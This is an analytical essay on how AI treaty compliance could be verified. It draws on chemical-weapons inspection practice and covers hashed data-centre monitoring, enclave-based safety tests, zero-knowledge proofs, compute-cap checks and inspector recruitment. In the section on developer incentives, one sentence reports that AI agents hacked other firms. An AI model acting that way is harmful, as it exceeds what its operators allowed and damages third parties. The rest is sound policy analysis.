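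### Seven rules and their counterparts

| Chemical rule | AI counterpart | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the minimum information | A narrow question that software answers with a yes or no | Small trials only |
| Keep sensitive papers at the plant | The developer keeps the data, and inspectors take only digital fingerprints of it | Fingerprinting is routine, but the monitoring devices are designs |
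| Facility agreement | An agreement for each data centre | None exists, but governments could write one now |
| Right to reject inspectors | The same right | Easy to copy, but rival governments might reject each other's experts |
| Blinded analysis | Tests inside a sealed part of a chip, or cryptographic proofs | A first test on a commercial model; proofs work for smaller models |
| Classification levels | The same levels, with a ban on storing model weights | No international scheme |
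| No liability for leaks | A compensation fund would be better | No international fund |

Limiting inspectors to the minimum information they need may work better at a data centre than at a chemical plant. An inspector who sees next year's prices on the ink maker's whiteboard can only promise not to write them down. Software can read a secret, give one answer and erase the rest. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls for "filterability", which means the inspected side should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile government.

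An inspectorate can also start by asking for the least sensitive information. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of the chips a company owns is much less sensitive than a record of what it did with them, because only the record contains weights and algorithms. Every large owner could declare its chips, and only the biggest developers would have to account for how they used them.

The digital version of the locked cabinet depends on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. Changing one letter of a file changes its hash, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the file. Inspectors can therefore take the hashes and leave the data with the developer. If they have a question six months later, the developer must produce a file that matches the hash. The ink maker's process diagram had no such protection, so someone could have altered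 it between visits.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of the signal going to the inspectors, so the developer can check that they receive only hashes. The device should make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Nobody had built one when Cankaya and colleagues wrote the paper, and they expected a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

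*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a similar record of the training itself, a chain of entries that the developer can add to but not rewrite. An outsider could use it to check whether a particular text was in the training data. With either method, the developer has to keep the underlying files for as long as inspectors might ask for them, because a deleted file would raise the same doubts as a missing invoice at a chemical plant.

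A facility agreement for a data centre needs no new technology. It could list the halls, racks and cables that inspectors may examine, and the instruments they may bring. But it would go out of date quickly, so it would need a review date. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

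Copying the OPCW's classification levels would also be easy, but even the highest, Highly Protected, would be inadequate for model weights. In the Douma case, an inspector gave outsiders a USB drive containing files classified at that level. An AI inspectorate should not hold weights at all. It should also delete most of its measurements once it reaches a conclusion. Daley warns that future AI systems may be able to infer far more from stored data than today's can.

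The OPCW's exemption from liability would be harder for an AI developer to accept than it was for a chemical company. A fund could compensate a developer for a leaked training method, but the weights of a leading model might be worth more than governments would put into the fund, and compensation would not retrieve the copies. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to rely more on preventing leaks than the OPCW does.

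### Testing a model without seeing it

The OPCW's blinded software protects only the inspected company's information, but a safety test of an AI model has to protect both the developer's weights and the testers' questions.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can do this in principle. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that others cannot forge. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software it loads and signs the results, producing a statement called an attestation. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved, and sends in its data only if they match. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company running the computer should be unable to read it.

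In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of this method to protect both a leading developer's weights and another organisation's secret test. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. The questions, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British government's institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

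The method also lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This resembles letting a chemical plant cover a machine once inspectors know it is not a reactor. Google would have needed a great deal of extra engineering to do this for all of its code, and AVERI accepted the gap. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. That is acceptable in a friendly trial, but a chemical inspectorate would not let a plant certify the inspectors' instruments.

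Larger models need many chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's protection now covers the links between several processors in one system. Trask and colleagues still describe secure testing across many machines as future work. They found that the time people spent on legal agreements and reviewing code had replaced computing power as the main obstacle.

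Enclaves have two weaknesses that matter for inspections. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's version, explains that an attestation describes the software at the start and does not reflect a later break-in. The second weakness is more serious. In 2025, researchers disclosed practical attacks by people with physical access to the machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix and proposes that the organisation looking after a machine vouch for it with a certificate. This helps a bank that rents computers from a cloud company it trusts, but in an inspection the certificate would come from the developer under suspicion.

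Both the inspectors and the developer therefore need to guard the machine. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", small groups of chips that the inspectors supply and secure while the developer controls what leaves the room. A cluster can take in a great deal of information but releases only a short answer. Harack and colleagues similarly propose a data centre that both sides have verified. The idea resembles the container that the French recommended in 1989, which neither side could open alone. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed building such clusters as work still to be done.

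Even if an enclave worked perfectly, a test run inside it would find only the dangerous abilities that someone thought to test for. The OPCW's blinded software has the same weakness, because it cannot report a chemical that is missing from its database.

### Proofs that reveal only a yes or no

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Its security depends on mathematics rather than on secrets stored in a chip, so physical access to the machine does not help a cheater forge a proof.

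In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a way for a developer to prove a language model's test score to an auditor. The developer first sends the auditor a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after receiving it, so the developer cannot train the model to pass. The developer then runs the model on the texts and sends the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

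For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds, and the auditor could check the result in under half a second. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times larger. If proving time grew in proportion, one proof on a text of 512 tokens would take nearly three hours, slow but tolerable. Nobody has shown that the method works at that size.

This proof would suit the limit on perplexity that OpenAI's leaders have proposed, because Liang and colleagues use the same kind of measure by default. The auditor would learn the model's score but not its weights. However, the developer would have to disclose the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret.

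The method is much less useful for a compute cap, because it covers what a finished model can do, not how the developer trained it. Proving the training is far harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and a leading language model is vastly larger than that network. *OVIG* (2026) describes such proofs as computationally demanding and difficult to use for routine training of large models, and calls attestation important but incomplete.

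### Checking a compute cap

In the earlier example, a data centre's 50,000 chips ran, according to the developer, at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days. The developer could explain 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but not another 0.36 × 10²⁶. Suppose that a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁶ operations, and that half of the explained operations went into one declared run. Even if all the unexplained operations had secretly gone into that run, its total would be 0.96 × 10²⁶, just under the cap. If the developer had declared a run of 0.7 × 10²⁶ and left the same amount unexplained, the total could have been as high as 1.06 × 10²⁶, and the inspectors could not have ruled out a violation.

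MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of Scher and Thiergart's report, says that inspectors could count the chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras, none of which requires new inventions.

The weak point is the figure of 40 per cent. At full speed, the chips could have performed 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly four times the cap. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a power meter reveals little about how much work the chips have done. The energy an operation takes depends on settings that the operator controls, so the same reading can mean a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. In the worst case, even with a perfect meter, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, or about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations in this data centre.

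With every additional check included, the bound fell to about 0.06, or 0.23 × 10²⁶ operations here, which would be good enough. But some of those checks are not possible today, and one of them relies on the assumption that the cheater is hiding a particular kind of work. The tests also used an older Nvidia chip, so the exact figures may differ for newer ones.

A simpler solution is to limit the cabling between chips. The declared run needs about 19,300 chips at 40 per cent of full speed. The developer could divide the other 30,700 into small groups with only slow links to the outside, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, so that they could not join the run. The 19,300 training chips could then break the cap only by averaging more than 67 per cent of full speed for 90 days, which would probably be very difficult in a large training run.

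The inspectors would still have to check that the declared run took place. They could pick hashed records at random and have a trusted cluster repeat the work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however many records there were. This would be a much better check than opening three of the ink maker's 12 filing cabinets.

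| | What inspectors see | What stays on site | What the report says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Their number, type and location, and some serial numbers | Floor plans and photographs | Whether the count matches the declaration |
| Connections | Cables between groups of chips | Wiring diagrams | Whether the isolated groups could have joined the run |
| Training run | Hashes, and whether each repeated sample matches | Weights, code and training data | Whether the samples match |
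| Customer use | Hashes and total operations | Questions and answers | Whether the total is plausible |
| The cap | Declared totals and the unexplained remainder | Detailed logs | Under the cap, over it, or impossible to determine |

The report needs the third answer because an inspectorate limited to yes or no would sometimes have to guess. The OPCW's inspectors likewise record an uncertainty when they cannot reach a conclusion.

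Future chips might count the operations they perform. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses building meters into chips, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that each chip attach a "receipt" to its results recording how many operations produced them. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model. Inspectors would then need to see less, but they would have to trust the meters.

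This inspection could protect the weights well but would do little to protect the layout of the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest escorting inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control, but inspectors sent to count 50,000 chips would still have to see them.

### Secrets that are easier to take

Inspectors should never have access to a machine from which they could copy an AI developer's model weights. A single copy could expose years of work, a greater loss than the one process a chemical company might lose to a careless inspector.

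Keeping inspectors away from such machines would not stop them from memorising a training method. Amodei said there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at an event described in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. Some chemical secrets, such as a reactor temperature, are even shorter. The difference is that a rival AI developer could try a leaked method within days on chips it already owned.

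AI secrets probably also lose their value faster than chemical ones. If AI methods go out of date within about two years, a five-year secrecy agreement like the OPCW's would outlast most of them.

The information that proves compliance can itself be secret. A developer that declares a large training run in advance tells its competitors that a new model is coming. If inspectors may ask whether a run exceeded various thresholds, four yes-or-no answers are enough to place its size in one of 16 ranges. Daley warns that repeated reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when a government combines them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The treaty should therefore fix one threshold and a reporting schedule independent of the developer's own.

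Daley also describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the kind that required inspections. Governments could likewise fail to agree on a compute cap, because no instrument can determine how much hidden computing they should tolerate.

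### Who would do the inspecting

The OPCW can recruit chemists who have never worked for the company they inspect. Few people understand how the largest AI models are trained well enough to detect cheating, and most of them probably work for the handful of companies that an inspectorate would visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Paying a hundred inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with $8 million to $13 million at current inspectors' pay.

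Governments could find that money, for example by charging the developers. It is harder to deal with inspectors who leave for the industry. The OPCW limits its staff to about seven years, and an AI inspector who left under such a limit would naturally look for work at one of the companies she had inspected. Paying former inspectors to stay out of the industry for a year or two would help, since much of what they knew would be out of date by then.

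Some of the OPCW's other protections would also fail with so few developers. Storing a report under a code number does not hide which company it is about if there are only six possibilities. When one of 4,441 chemical plants is chosen at random, its owner can be sure that the choice implies no suspicion, but the leading AI developers would all expect frequent visits.

The right to reject inspectors is a more serious problem. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and each government would want to keep the other's experts away from its companies. If both used this right, each would have to rely on inspectors from third countries on a matter it considered vital to its security.

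One solution is to admit inspectors from rival countries but give them simple jobs. For 13 years under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors did not need to know how either plant made missiles. A Chinese inspector in Texas could likewise count chips and guard a device on the outgoing cables without reading any code. The harder analysis could take place inside a trusted cluster that both governments had approved.

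### What is easier about AI

Chips are easier to follow than chemicals. A country can make thiodiglycol in an ordinary plant, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 70 per cent of declared transfers of scheduled chemicals in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they use. Inspectors could track new chips from these few factories to the data centres where companies install them.

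Large data centres are also hard to hide. Satellites can reliably detect those that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-type chips. An inspectorate could keep staff at the largest sites permanently, which the OPCW could not do at thousands of chemical plants.

But a smaller site could still break the cap. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Companies and governments have also bought many chips already. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner but identified the sites of only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a treaty to fail as training becomes more efficient.

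Digital records could make it easier to start an investigation. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Convention, perhaps partly because doing so means publicly accusing another country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual readings from chips or power supplies should trigger an inspection automatically. Developers would want a say in setting the trigger, because a false alarm could bring inspectors into a data centre during an important training run.

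### What would persuade developers to accept

Chemical companies risked losing export sales if their countries stayed outside the treaty. Members of an AI treaty could create a similar incentive by agreeing to sell advanced chips only to countries that admit inspectors. Because these chips have few suppliers, the rule would be easier to enforce than one on chemicals. Baker and colleagues add that reliable checks on how buyers use chips might let the United States relax its broad export bans. That would give chip makers a reason to support inspections.

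Chemical companies hoped that the treaty would replace export controls, but it did not, which suggests some caution. So far, the United States has kept AI agreements and export controls separate. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left out chip controls when he proposed the system to Chinese officials in September 2026. In December, Rhodium Group wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* that the United States had not decided whether to bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them strictly, and considered a middle path more likely.

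*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should seek a mutual deal by threatening to restrict trade. The same threat would have little effect on American developers, since their own government controls much of the supply. The risk of losing foreign customers might influence them more. Daley suggests that countries penalize violations by suspending access to each other's markets, but this would be a weak threat to developers that sell little in the other country.

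Concern for their reputation would probably give AI developers less reason to accept inspection than it gave chemical companies in the 1980s. AI developers have had to explain why their agents hacked other firms, but they can respond by inviting evaluators they choose themselves, which is less risky for them than admitting inspectors from a rival country.

The biggest difference is how much companies must give up to comply. Most companies lost no legitimate sales to the ban on chemical weapons, so they gave up only some privacy and staff time. A compute cap would stop developers from building the products they most want to sell. A required safety test is closer to the Convention, because a developer whose model passed could sell it as before.

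Inspection would give developers evidence that their competitors are also holding back, a benefit that chemical companies hardly needed. OpenAI's leaders have said that cautious companies otherwise fall behind. This evidence may be the best reason for a developer to accept a cap, but only if its main competitors in both countries are subject to it. Chinese and Western researchers are at least studying the question together, as Shih, Song and colleagues did in November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). Daley points out that a government expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join, because monitoring would give its rival time to respond.
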